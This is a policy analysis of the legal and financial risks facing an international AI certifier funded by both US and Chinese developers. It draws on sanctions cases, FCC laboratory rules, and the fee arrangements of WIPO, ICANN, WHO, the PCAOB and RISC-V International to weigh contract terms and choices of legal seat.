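Companies can sue the US government, and even a Chinese company can win at least temporary protection, as Alibaba did over its lobbyists. The US sanctions on the ICC have also led to several lawsuits. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that Trump's order unconstitutionally restricted two American lawyers' advice to the ICC, but the injunction protected only those two people. A judge in Maine gave two others temporary protection. The government issued a licence to an American prosecutor at the ICC rather than defend the sanctions against his lawsuit.

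Foreigners outside the United States have a weaker legal position. In May 2026 a judge in Washington granted an injunction to the American husband and daughter of Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert under the same sanctions. An appeals court put the injunction on hold, and two of its judges suggested that the Constitution's free-speech protection might not cover a foreign national acting abroad. The Albanese case is therefore the more worrying precedent for a certifier in Geneva. Just Security's account comes from one of the two winning lawyers in New York, who considers the overall record unfavourable to the government.

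An American safety researcher who advised a blocked certifier could argue that the advice was protected speech. A developer that wanted to pay the certifier would have a harder case, because the successful lawsuits concerned expert services rather than money.

Courts can also restrain informal pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which involved a New York regulator's dealings with insurers and banks, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce companies into cutting ties with an advocacy group to punish its speech. A certifier could cite this precedent if an official threatened its bank over a critical report, but it would have to prove that the official coerced the bank and did not just make a request.

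Chinese companies can sue government agencies over specific decisions, but the courts do not hear challenges to general regulations or to acts of state in foreign affairs. Decisions to impose countermeasures under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law are final. Under the chip guidance, companies had no published decision to challenge. Chinese courts also work under the party's leadership. A Chinese developer that wanted to keep paying would almost certainly lobby officials rather than sue them.

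The certifier would likely learn of an American ban from a dated public document that states its legal basis, but it may first learn of Chinese disapproval when a payment doesn't arrive.

### Devaluing the certificate

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, requires radio devices such as phones and routers to be authorised before companies can sell them in the United States. For many of these devices, the manufacturer pays an FCC-recognised laboratory to test the product and an FCC-recognised certification body to review the results. The FCC estimates that laboratories in China test about three-quarters of the electronics used in the United States.

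In May 2025 the FCC voted to refuse recognition to laboratories and certification bodies owned, controlled or directed by parties it considers a security risk. A 10 percent ownership stake is enough to disqualify one. That September it began proceedings to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories it linked to the Chinese government. It has also proposed a wider ban that would cover laboratories in China, regardless of who owns them.

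Under the rule, a manufacturer can still pay one of these laboratories, but it can't use the results to get a product onto the American market, even if they are accurate. It has to pay for another test elsewhere.

A similar rule for AI would be easy to write. Suppose a research institute under a Chinese ministry owned 15 percent of the certifier. Even if Treasury blocked the institute, the 50 percent rule would not block the certifier, but a rule like the FCC's would disqualify it. A non-profit certifier without owners would avoid the ownership test, but regulators could still ask who controlled its board.

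China's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that it can withhold recognition of a foreign certification too. Its aviation regulator grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two fatal crashes. The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but the Chinese regulator did not set its own conditions for a return until December 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with it in January 2023. The regulator had raised technical concerns, and relations with Washington were poor, so it is difficult to say how much of the delay was political.

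Beijing could withhold recognition from an international certificate for chatbots by keeping its current rules. China already requires many public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. If the Cyberspace Administration continued to require its own review, the certificate would have no legal effect in China.

A certificate that one government rejects may still be useful elsewhere. A Chinese developer might show it to customers in Brazil or Indonesia, and an American developer might show it to insurers. But if neither home government accepted it, the fee would be an obvious expense to cut.

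### Warning signs and contract terms

The ICC had warning before Treasury listed the court itself. The first sanctions on its staff came twenty months earlier. Three months before the listing, Rubio promised to take the court apart "brick by brick, if necessary", according to JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026). A certifier should immediately review its dependence on American banks and software if Treasury sanctions one of its officials or a cabinet secretary calls for it to be closed.

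A government may give more formal notice before refusing to recognize a certifier. The FCC proposed its laboratory rule in May 2024, a year before adopting it, and invited public comments. A certifier could use that time to change its ownership or board.

Warning signs from China are more ambiguous. A bank might ask for new documents about a payment it had approved the year before, or a developer's employees might stop attending meetings. Either could have an ordinary explanation, but if the same thing happened at several Chinese developers in one month, official guidance would be a more likely cause.

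A contract cannot prevent any of this, but it can limit the losses:

| Event | Useful contract term |
|---|---|
| Treasury blocks the certifier | A licensed payment into a frozen account settles the developer's debt |
| A government forbids one developer to pay | Work for that developer stops, while other developers' certificates remain valid |
| Officials discourage payment without a written order | The developer may leave on notice for a fixed sum, without giving reasons |
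| A government refuses to recognise the certificate | The fee falls, and the developer may give its test records to a domestic auditor where the law allows |
| New export rules interrupt an examination | The certifier deletes the model weights and charges only for completed work |

Paying in stages would do the most to limit a developer's loss. Suppose a developer pays $15 million in advance for three years of work, and Treasury blocks the certifier after six months. Without a licence, the developer could not recover the approximately $12.5 million it had paid for work not yet done. If it had paid $1.25 million at the start of each quarter, it could lose at most one quarter's fee.

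The contract should also prepare for a very short wind-down. After Treasury sanctioned Al-Haq and other organisations on 4 September 2025, OFAC's *General License No. 10* (2025) gave people until 4 October to wind down their dealings with them. Any payment to the organisations had to go into a blocked account. A certifier holding a developer's weights would need to be able to delete them and close the examination within a month, possibly without receiving any more money it could use.

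A right to leave without giving reasons would help a Chinese developer that had received informal instructions to leave and could not admit it. But a developer that expected to fail its examination could use the same right. The certifier should therefore be free to publish that an examination ended early, even when it doesn't know why.

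## Bodies that firms from both countries already pay

American and Chinese companies already pay several of the same bodies, and some of those Chinese companies are on US government lists. Huawei, which has been on the US Entity List since 2019, files more international patent applications than any other company and pays the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, for each one. Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, pays ICANN, a Californian non-profit, for the right to sell internet domain names, and neither this payment nor Huawei's attracts much attention.

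These payments buy a service that reveals little about the firms that pay. The record is more mixed for bodies that also need to inspect something, as an AI certifier would.

### WIPO and international patent fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is a UN agency in Geneva with 194 member states. Under the Patent Cooperation Treaty of 1970, an inventor can file one international application instead of a separate one in each country. The application secures a filing date in more than 150 countries and includes a search for earlier inventions. National patent offices still decide whether to grant a patent.

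WIPO received 976.4 million Swiss francs across 2024 and 2025, 95 percent of it from user fees, according to WIPO (2026). Patent applicants paid 742.4 million francs, or 76 percent of the total, and trademark applicants paid another 17 percent. Member states' assessed contributions came to 36.5 million francs, less than 4 percent, although these states approve the budget and set the fees.

The patent system earns more than it costs, and WIPO spends part of the surplus on other work. In 2025 it used 15.7 million francs of patent income to support activities that states' contributions are meant to finance, and 6.9 million to cover a deficit in its system for registering industrial designs, according to WIPO's *Report by the External Auditor on the Financial Statements* (2026). The auditor noted a "growing dependence" on the systems that run a surplus. A certifier that used large developers'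 fees to pay for work in poorer countries could come to depend on those fees in the same way.

China and the United States are the two largest sources of applications. In 2025, applicants from China filed 73,718 of about 275,900 (27 percent), and applicants from the United States filed 52,617 (19 percent), Xinhua reported. Huawei filed 7,523.

WIPO's patent income averages about 1,350 francs per application. At that average, Chinese applicants would have paid roughly 100 million francs in 2025, American applicants 71 million and Huawei 10 million. These are rough estimates because the fee depends on the length of the application and some applicants get discounts. Chinese local governments have also subsidised many patent costs, so applicants did not always pay the whole fee themselves.

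Most applicants pay WIPO's fees through their national patent office. An American company normally pays the US office and a Chinese company pays the Chinese one, and each office forwards WIPO's share to Geneva. A Chinese applicant can therefore pay in yuan at home and leave the foreign transfer to a government agency, but that agency could stop forwarding the money.

#### How WIPO treats sanctioned applicants

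WIPO checks applicants against the UN Security Council's sanctions list, not against American or Chinese lists. WIPO's *International Applications Linked to United Nations Security Council Sanctions* (2018) describes the procedure. Whenever staff add or change a name in the patent database, software compares it with the UN list and sends any likely match to the chief compliance officer. If the match were real, WIPO presumes it would have to refuse the fee. It would then treat the application as withdrawn before searching or publishing it.

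By 2018 the checks had produced only false matches, typically people who shared a name with someone on the list. WIPO later reported to the same working group that monitoring had again found no listed applicant. The checks could miss a company that was listed only after it had applied. The Security Council listed one North Korean entity in 2017, nine years after the entity had applied for a patent and long after WIPO had finished with the application.

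UN sanctions on North Korea limit transfers of technology but exempt the minimum information needed for a patent application. Someone in North Korea filed an application on a restricted technology in November 2015, and WIPO processed and published it. After press reports, a UN panel of experts investigated and found that WIPO had followed the treaty.

For AI developers, which sanctions list a certifier uses matters more than the procedure. The United States and China can each block a Security Council listing, so a developer such as Zhipu could not be added to the UN list unless Beijing agreed. A certifier that used only that list would probably never have to turn away a major Chinese or American developer.

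Its bank might still do so. WIPO relies on banks for a second check on where payments come from, and banks have delayed some transfers while they investigated the sender. In practice, WIPO's screening has mainly given banks evidence that a payment was legitimate.

Sanctions on banks can stop companies from paying a foreign body. In 2022, US sanctions on certain Russian banks in effect prevented American companies with patents in Russia from paying fees to Rospatent, the Russian patent office, as National Law Review's *Russian Sanctions Create Patent Risks* explained. Treasury first gave them a short period to wind down some transactions, and in May 2022 it issued a general licence that allowed patent payments again.

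#### What happened when relations worsened

In 2020 the US government campaigned against a Chinese candidate to lead WIPO, arguing that China's record on intellectual property made her unsuitable. Daren Tang of Singapore won. Companies from both countries kept filing international patent applications through WIPO during the dispute. Huawei, which the US put on the Entity List in 2019, has been the largest applicant every year since 2017.

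The companies had a strong reason to stay, since leaving would have meant filing separately in dozens of countries. Leaving also would not have kept their technology from rivals, because WIPO publishes applications, normally eighteen months after the first filing.

### ICANN and domain-name fees

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the system that lets computers find a website by its name. It is a non-profit corporation in California that was not created by a treaty or statute. It collects fees under contracts with registries, which run endings such as .com, and registrars, which sell domain names to the public.

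ICANN received $155 million in the year to June 2025, according to its unaudited accounts. Registries paid 58 percent of this in fees, and registrars paid 36 percent. Most of the money depended on how many domain names customers registered or renewed. ICANN received $127 million in the nine months to March 2026. It does not break these totals down by country.

Several AI developers pay ICANN, including Google, which runs the .app and .dev endings, and Alibaba, one of the largest registrars in China. A registrar pays $4,000 a year for accreditation, plus about 20 cents for each year of registration it sells. In return, it can sell domain names that work everywhere on the internet, which no organisation competing with ICANN can offer.

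ICANN registrars vote on their own fees. In the vote for the 2026 financial year, only 99 of 2,447 eligible registrars took part, and 85 approved the fees. NicNames' *ICANN Registrars Approve FY26 Registrar-Level Fees Following Majority Vote* reports that those 85 represented 92 percent of the fees paid in 2024, enough to pass them. Because votes are weighted by payment, a few large companies can decide the result. If an AI certifier copied this rule and American developers paid most of its fees, they could set the budget without any Chinese votes.

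#### How ICANN handles US sanctions

ICANN is an American corporation, so it has to follow every OFAC rule. In its 2012 guidebook for companies applying to run new domain endings, ICANN warned that it could not serve blocked parties without a licence. It said it had sought licences for applicants from sanctioned countries before, but that it had no duty to do so and that OFAC might refuse.

This left applicants from countries such as Iran dependent on the discretion of both an American organisation and an American agency. In 2018 a group of ICANN's participants recommended that ICANN commit to applying for a licence whenever an otherwise qualified applicant needed one, and that it look into getting general licences. ICANN's board accepted the recommendations in 2019. A certifier based in the United States could make the same commitment to Chinese developers from the start, but Treasury could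 still refuse the licence.

None of this has affected the main Chinese domain companies so far. If Treasury blocked Alibaba, ICANN would need a licence to keep taking Alibaba's fees, and many owners might have to move their domain names to another registrar.

Companies, including Chinese ones, have kept paying ICANN despite political pressure on it. When the US government gave up its formal oversight role in 2016, some Republican senators warned that China would gain influence over the internet. Beijing has long wanted governments to have more say over domain names through the UN, and it also requires domain companies operating in China to hold a licence from its industry ministry. In March 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russian domain names, saying it had to remain neutral.

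ICANN is the clearest evidence that Chinese AI developers will pay an American body, under American law, for something they need. But it examines a registrar's finances and procedures, not its technology.

### The World Health Organization: a certificate and a levy

The World Health Organization (WHO) collects money from manufacturers through one payment that resembles a certification fee and another that is closer to an industry levy.

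#### Prequalification

WHO examines vaccines, medicines and diagnostic tests and publishes a list of those that meet its standards. UNICEF and other UN agencies use the list to decide what to buy. Manufacturers pay a fee for the assessment and then an annual fee to keep a product on the list. These fees vary by type of product and have covered only part of the cost. Donors such as the Gates Foundation have paid much of the rest.

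This payment is the closest of those described here to the one an AI developer would make. WHO reviews confidential data, tests samples and inspects factories, and it can refuse or withdraw its approval. It has also prequalified competing vaccines from the two countries against the virus that causes cervical cancer, approving Gardasil from the American company Merck in 2009 and Cecolin from the Chinese company Innovax in 2021.

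WHO relies on national regulators for part of the work. It will prequalify a vaccine only if it considers the regulator in the producing country competent, and it accepted China's regulator in 2011. That regulator continues to oversee Innovax, so WHO's inspectors do not need permanent access to the factory. Prequalification therefore combines examining the product with something like the certification of jurisdictions that Trager and colleagues proposed for AI.

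WHO's emergency listings, which are temporary and separate from prequalification, show how governments treat such an approval when relations are poor. During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO listed vaccines from Pfizer and from the Chinese companies Sinopharm and Sinovac. From November 2021, the United States let in foreign travellers who had received any vaccine on WHO's list, including the two Chinese ones, which American regulators had never authorised. China never approved Pfizer's vaccine for general use on the mainland. A WHO listing therefore had a legal effect in the United States that it lacked in China.

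#### The influenza contribution

Influenza manufacturers also pay an annual "Partnership Contribution" to WHO under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. WHO's member states adopted the Framework unanimously in 2011 as a resolution, not a treaty. WHO asks for the money from makers of vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that use its influenza network, a group of laboratories that collect and study flu viruses from around the world. The contributions total about $28 million a year, which was half the estimated cost of running the network when the Framework began.

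WHO identifies who should pay by sending a questionnaire to existing contributors, companies and institutions that do influenza research, and all recorded recipients of samples of viruses with pandemic potential. It then sets each company's amount based on the company's "nature and capacities", according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The money pays for laboratories and training in countries that need them, and for pandemic response. Manufacturers get to use the network's viruses and data.

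American and Chinese manufacturers have both contributed to WHO's PIP Framework. It is unclear whether the American ones have kept paying since the United States left WHO in January 2026. The scheme is still running, since WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution Questionnaire 2026* (2026) asks companies to answer in full even if they have done so before. In April, Anne Huvos, the head of the Framework's secretariat, marked the Framework's fifteenth year by describing what manufacturers' money had achieved.

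American companies have reasons to keep paying WHO. US law does not forbid it, and vaccine makers still need current viruses. Companies that receive samples also sign contracts with WHO, and the US withdrawal does not end those contracts. But the Framework has no strong way to collect from a company that refuses to pay, and a manufacturer with large federal contracts might not want to be seen funding an organisation that the White House has rejected.

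Countries have shared viruses less reliably than manufacturers have paid their contributions. In August 2018, during the first months of the tariff war, the New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of H7N9, a dangerous strain of bird flu, from American laboratories for more than a year. The Framework calls on countries to share such viruses quickly. The delay began before the tariffs, so the trade dispute cannot fully explain it. Manufacturers' contributions to the scheme did not guarantee that laboratories would receive the samples they needed.

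### The PCAOB: fees without inspections

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the audit regulator whose mandatory fees Kalkar and colleagues took as a model. It was created in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A listed company's share of the "accounting support fee" depends on its market value, and an audit firm may not give a clean opinion to a company whose fee is overdue.

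The fee will raise $306 million in 2026, 18.4 percent less than in 2025, toward a total budget of $362 million, CFO Dive reported. A company with 0.1 percent of the total market value would therefore pay at most $306,000. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

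Chinese companies listed in New York, including Alibaba and Baidu, owe the fee like other companies listed there. For most of the PCAOB's history, they paid it while China kept inspectors away from the firms that audited them. The Chinese government said that audit files could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections in China infringed its sovereignty. The two sides signed a document-sharing agreement in 2013 and attempted a trial inspection a few years later, but neither led to regular access. A revised securities law, in force from March 2020, then barred Chinese companies and individuals from giving securities-related documents to foreigners without official approval.

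#### How access finally came

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented much of its sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act banned trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies risked losing their American listings.

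China signed a new agreement with the PCAOB in August 2022. The PCAOB said it could choose which firms and audits to examine, see complete files and interview staff. Inspectors could view but not take away some sensitive material, such as personal data. China's securities regulator described the agreement more cautiously, saying the PCAOB would receive files through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews.

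That autumn more than 30 PCAOB staff travelled to Hong Kong and examined eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In May 2023 it reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits.

Two weeks before the agreement, five of the most sensitive companies, all state-owned and including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would delist from New York. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but leaving also kept their recent audit files away from American inspectors. With an AI certifier, developers that do little government work might similarly agree to an examination while those closest to the state stay out.

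The agreement still holds. In a statement on the 2026 budget, one board member said it would support inspections in mainland China and Hong Kong "at current levels". According to another PCAOB statement, the delisting law had "finally opened up" audits there, which government agencies had failed to do. This explanation is convincing because China had received fees and requests for years, but gave way when its companies were about to lose access to American investors.

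The threat to the inspections now comes from Washington. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports that the PCAOB survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it. Canadian Accountant, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was pressing for further cuts and that the PCAOB would substantially reduce its inspection staff, then about 500. Companies must pay the PCAOB's fee, but the SEC approves the PCAOB's budget and can still cut it.

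Alibaba pays the PCAOB a fee, but the PCAOB inspects Alibaba's auditor, whereas most proposed AI certifiers would inspect the firm that pays them. Beijing objected to the PCAOB's inspections because audit files contain a good deal about the client, but those files do not contain the software that runs Alibaba's business.

### The World Digital Technology Academy: AI certificates with unknown finances

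The World Digital Technology Academy (WDTA) is the only one of the five bodies that works mainly on digital technology standards and has certified an AI system. It is a non-governmental organisation based in Geneva and founded in April 2023. It advertises itself as being "under the auspices of the United Nations", and UN officials have spoken at its events, but it is not a UN agency and states do not pay it assessed contributions.

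In April 2024 the academy published two security standards at a side event of a UN technology conference in Geneva. Researchers from Nvidia and other organisations wrote the one on testing generative AI applications, and employees of Ant, an Alibaba affiliate, wrote the one on testing large language models, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Ant, Baidu, Tencent collaborate with US firms OpenAI, Nvidia*. A third standard followed on 6 September, covering data leaks, tampering with models and suppliers that break the rules. *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft* (Chen and Feng, 2024) reported that Ant, Tencent and Baidu worked on it with Microsoft, Google and Meta.

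The companies did this work while Washington was tightening its chip controls. GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards* called it a rare collaboration that was unlikely to ease tensions between the governments but might help the two industries work together later. American law posed little obstacle because the companies were writing standards for publication and did not have to show one another their models.

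#### Was anyone certified?

The academy launched a certification programme at a UN-related event on 21 September 2024, according to Science and Technology Daily's *UN Meet Focuses on Global Digital Identity Framework* (2024). At a forum in Hong Kong in February 2025, the payment service AlipayHK became "one of the first" operators certified for the security of its language-model applications, according to its parent, Ant International. In July 2025, the academy said that pilot certifications were under way in finance and healthcare, and that it planned to expand in the Asia-Pacific region. No American developer is known to have been certified.

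The AlipayHK certificate has an obvious weakness because Ant employees wrote the standard it is based on. Ant International identified that standard as AI STR-02, a method for testing language models. A company can write a good standard and meet it honestly, but outsiders would want to know who ran the tests and who paid the testers. The announcement doesn't name an examiner or give a price.

It is also unclear who funds the academy. One visible supporter is Cyberport, a technology park owned by the Hong Kong government. In February 2025, Cyberport agreed to work with the academy on AI testing and to host its planned Asia-Pacific institute, but Cyberport (2025) does not mention any payment. An office there could still be a problem for a certifier that wanted American recognition, since the FCC's rule for laboratories shows that the US government is prepared to reject test results because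 of who controls the tester.

The academy therefore shows that engineers from rival AI companies can write a standard together. It is much weaker evidence on fees, because outsiders cannot tell whether American companies gave it money or only their employees' time, and because the known certificate covers a payment app's use of AI, which is very different from examining a frontier model.

### How the bodies compare

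| Body | Who pays | Latest amount | Basis | What the payer gets | When relations worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO | Patent applicants | 742.4 million francs in 2024–25 | Treaty | One filing for 150+ countries | Filings and fees continued |
| ICANN | Domain registries and registrars | $155 million from all sources, year to June 2025 | Contract | The right to run or sell domain names | Chinese and American firms kept paying |
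| WHO prequalification | Makers of vaccines, medicines and tests | Varies by product | WHO's fee schedule | A place on the list UN buyers use | WHO approved products from both countries |
| WHO influenza scheme | Influenza manufacturers | About $28 million a year | Resolution of member states | Viruses and data from the network | China withheld some samples; effect of US exit on payments unclear |
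| PCAOB | US-listed companies and broker-dealers | $306 million for 2026 | US statute | A continued US listing | Fees continued, but China blocked inspections until 2022 |
| WDTA | Unclear | Unclear | Voluntary participation | A security certificate | Firms from both countries worked on standards in 2024 |

Companies kept paying through trade wars and sanctions when they got something valuable that they could not buy elsewhere. The legal basis seems to have mattered less, since payments to WIPO rest on a treaty, those to ICANN on a contract and those to the PCAOB on a national law. An AI certificate does not yet offer anything comparable, because a developer can still sell its models in both countries without one. A developer would lose much less by leaving the certifier than Huawei would by giving up international patents.

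### What is different about frontier AI

None of these bodies routinely examines secret technology that both governments consider important to national power. WIPO comes closest, because it holds unpublished patent applications from Huawei and American chip companies. But applicants know that WIPO will publish them, and a patent then gives the owner legal protection. Both countries also require a security check before an inventor can apply abroad to patent an invention made at home, so inventions that officials consider too sensitive never reach WIPO.

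A frontier AI certifier would want to see much of the information such a check is meant to withhold, including unreleased models and evidence of how well they carry out cyberattacks. A leak would also do more damage than at the other bodies, because anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model the same day on rented chips. Someone with a copy of a vaccine maker's confidential file would still need a factory, trained staff and regulatory approval before selling anything.

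WHO's inspectors see trade secrets and have worked in both countries for years, but neither government has had much reason to keep them out, because neither regards a cervical cancer vaccine as a military asset. Audit files are also less sensitive than model weights, yet China opened them to the PCAOB only after nearly two decades and a threat to about 200 companies' listings. The "look but don't take" rule in the 2022 agreement could be useful for AI. For instance, it could let examiners test a model on the developer's premises without copying it, though it would not stop them from remembering what the developer's engineers told them.

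A frontier certifier would also have fewer payers than WIPO. Huawei is WIPO's largest patent applicant but files less than 3 percent of the total, so WIPO could lose it with little change to its budget. A frontier certifier might have ten customers. If each paid the same fee and Beijing told four Chinese developers to leave, the certifier would immediately lose 40 percent of its income and could no longer claim to be international.

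Frontier models also change faster than the things these bodies approve. WHO can rely on a vaccine being made in much the same way for years, with the home regulator watching for changes. An AI certifier would need new access for each updated model.

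## Choosing the certifier's legal form, seat and way of collecting money

The legal form and home country that the founders choose for a shared certifier would affect which government could close it, demand its files or delay its money. Neither choice would take the certifier outside American and Chinese law, because much of that law applies to the technology, banks and people it uses.

| Arrangement | Law over the body | Law over its bank | Law over its staff | Law over its suppliers |
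|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private non-profit in the United States | All American sanctions and export rules | Treasury's lists | Chinese staff may need licences to see controlled technology | Few American limits on serving it |
| Private non-profit in China | Chinese registration, data and secrecy law | Chinese currency rules | Chinese secrecy law; Americans remain US persons | Advanced American chips need a licence |
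| Private association in Switzerland or Singapore | Local law, plus American rules on any American items it holds | Local law, plus American sanctions if it handles dollars | Local law; Americans remain US persons | American software and chips stay under export rules |
| Treaty organisation | Its treaty and its agreement with the host country | Same as for any other customer | Immunity for official acts, in states that grant it | Same as for any other customer |
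| Two national certifiers | Each under its home country's law | Each under its home country's law | Mostly home-country law | Mostly home-country law |

### A non-profit in either rival country

An American non-profit would be the simplest form for American developers, and Chinese companies already pay one, ICANN. But American courts and congressional committees could subpoena the certifier's files, including a Chinese developer's test results. That developer might then struggle to persuade Chinese officials that it was not supplying data to a foreign law-enforcement body.

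A Chinese non-profit would worry American developers for similar reasons. China requires certification bodies to obtain government approval, and a non-profit association normally needs a government department to sponsor its registration.

American developers would also lose a useful exemption. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sending unclassified software abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a specified standard and gives no third party the key. The exemption excludes files deliberately stored in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Opening an office in Geneva would not make it easier for a Chinese certifier to get advanced chips. The Bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or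 ultimate parent in China needs a licence for them wherever it is located.

### A private association in a third country

In Switzerland, founders can create an association by adopting written statutes, without government approval or minimum capital. In Singapore, they would usually form a company limited by guarantee. Singapore is less attractive if the certifier wants its own AI chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of buyers diverting such chips in five countries, which include Singapore but not Switzerland.

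Basing the certifier in a neutral country would not put it beyond the reach of US authorities. In May 2015 Swiss police arrested seven football officials in Zurich at the request of US prosecutors, who were investigating bribery connected with FIFA, the sport's governing body. FIFA is a Swiss association, but some of the bribe money had passed through American banks.

#### Why American export rules still apply

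US export rules still apply to American items abroad, so a Geneva certifier would generally need a licence to send an American company's unpublished test tools to Zhipu. Writing its own tools would help, because foreign-made software is usually outside the rules for China if controlled American software makes up no more than 25 percent of its value. However, encryption software must meet extra conditions, and separate rules cover some foreign products of American technology.

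According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, US export law restricts only certain activities by US persons abroad, such as weapons proliferation and some military-intelligence work. An American in Geneva could therefore normally examine Zhipu's model using Swiss tools.

Sanctions law applies to US persons much more broadly. ACC Docket's *The OFAC/Export Control Evasion and Facilitation Prohibitions* gives a Treasury definition of a US person that includes any organisation formed under American law and its foreign branches. An American certifier's Geneva branch would therefore be a US person, but a separate Swiss association would not. The association would still be barred from causing its American employees or bank to breach sanctions. NYU Compliance & Enforcement explains that this applies even if the Americans do not know they are committing a breach.

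A seat outside the US makes it easier to share export-controlled technology with Chinese staff. A certifier based in California would need a licence to show a Chinese employee technology that needs a licence for export to China. A foreign employer can sometimes share that technology without a licence if it may lawfully hold it, the employee is permanent, and it has procedures to stop the technology from reaching anyone else. One accepted procedure is to have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and to screen them for "substantive contacts" with China and other arms-embargoed countries.

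The Bureau presumes that an employee is a risk if they have substantive contacts with China, such as regular travel there, a home there or a salary from there. Nationality alone does not disqualify anyone. An engineer who had settled in Geneva but flew home to Chengdu every New Year could have difficulty, and one on loan from Moonshot and still on its payroll almost certainly would. A certifier would therefore do better to hire its own examiners than to borrow them from developers.

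### RISC-V International's move to Switzerland

RISC-V International moved from the United States to Switzerland because its members feared American restrictions. It maintains RISC-V, an open set of basic instructions that software uses to operate a processor. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began designing RISC-V in 2010, and 36 founding members launched the RISC-V Foundation, as the body was then called, in 2015. When it decided to move, it had more than 325 paying member organisations, including Qualcomm, Alibaba and Huawei, according to eeNews Europe's *RISC-V Foundation will move to Switzerland*.

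The chief executive, Calista Redmond, explained the decision in 2019 by saying that people around the world had told her they would be "a lot more comfortable" if the foundation were incorporated outside the United States. The South China Morning Post reported that American restrictions had not affected the foundation's work, but that some foreign members worried they might. According to RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V*, no single country, company or event prompted the move, and the foundation first mentioned it in December 2018. Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List five months later.

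RISC-V International incorporated as a Swiss association in March 2020 and introduced a new membership structure at the same time. As a foreign association, it was no longer itself a US person under sanctions law. Its position under export law hardly changed, because its specifications are public and the rules already excluded published information. RISC-V International says the move did not circumvent any existing restriction and eased uncertainty about future ones.

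Some members of Congress have since tried to restrict the Americans who take part. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, members of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) argued that the department could require US persons to get a licence before working with China on RISC-V. The committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat signed, as did Marco Rubio, then a senator. Rubio accused China of developing open-source chip designs "to dodge our sanctions", according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC-V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that American controls at the time covered mainly hardware and applied to chip architectures only in narrow circumstances.

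Senator Mark Warner (2025) listed the Swiss move itself among his concerns in a letter to the Bureau of Industry and Security. He wrote that Chinese companies, including Huawei and Phytium, both on the Entity List, held nearly half the board seats. He urged the Bureau to consider applying its deemed-export powers when American companies contribute to projects that listed Chinese companies help to govern. He also named other bodies with Chinese members, including the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees widely used AI software.

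A Swiss seat would not protect American members from such a rule, which would apply to them directly. An AI certifier would also be more exposed than RISC-V International because it needs access to unpublished models. It could answer Warner's complaint about governance by barring employees of all developers, American and Chinese, from its board. Excluding only listed Chinese companies would be a smaller change, but Beijing might consider it discriminatory.

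### A treaty organisation and its immunities

States create a treaty organisation by agreement, and its host country usually grants it immunities. Under these, police may not enter its premises without permission, courts cannot order it to hand over its archives, and prosecutors cannot charge its staff over official acts. For a certifier, protecting the archives would matter most, since the archives might contain unreleased model weights from both countries.

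An organisation can sometimes get immunities without a treaty of its own. Switzerland has granted them to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and to the vaccine alliance Gavi, both foundations under Swiss law. The United States extended immunities to the Global Fund by executive order in 2006. A certifier could start as a private foundation and ask for similar treatment later, although both the Global Fund and Gavi had strong government support and a certifier might not.

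Immunities bind only the states that grant them. The International Criminal Court has immunities in the Netherlands, where it is based, but they did not stop the US Treasury from adding the court itself, not just its officials, to the blocking list in October 2026. The immunities also don't cover the court's bank or software suppliers, which have their own reasons to obey Treasury.

A state that recognises an organisation's immunity may still not extend it to commercial work. Fishermen and farmers in India sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, over damage from a power station it had helped to finance. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the lender had only the immunity a foreign government would have, which generally excludes commercial activity. A certifier that sells examinations could struggle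 to argue that its work is not commercial.

Immunity can also harm the developers it is meant to reassure. If the certifier leaked OpenAI's weights, OpenAI might be unable to sue it in any court. The contract should provide for arbitration and state when the certifier will waive its immunity.

#### Export permission for treaty inspectors

Treaty organisations still need permission under American export rules. *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), gives a few of them standing permission by name. For example, exporters may send certain equipment and software to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, Toronto or Tokyo for nuclear inspections. The agency may take them to any country if it keeps them under control and returns them when it no longer needs them there.

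The permission given to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members include China, also covers technical knowledge. Its foreign inspectors may learn controlled technology by looking at American equipment or talking to a site's staff, provided they strictly protect confidential business information. The permission does not let them take away samples collected in the United States.

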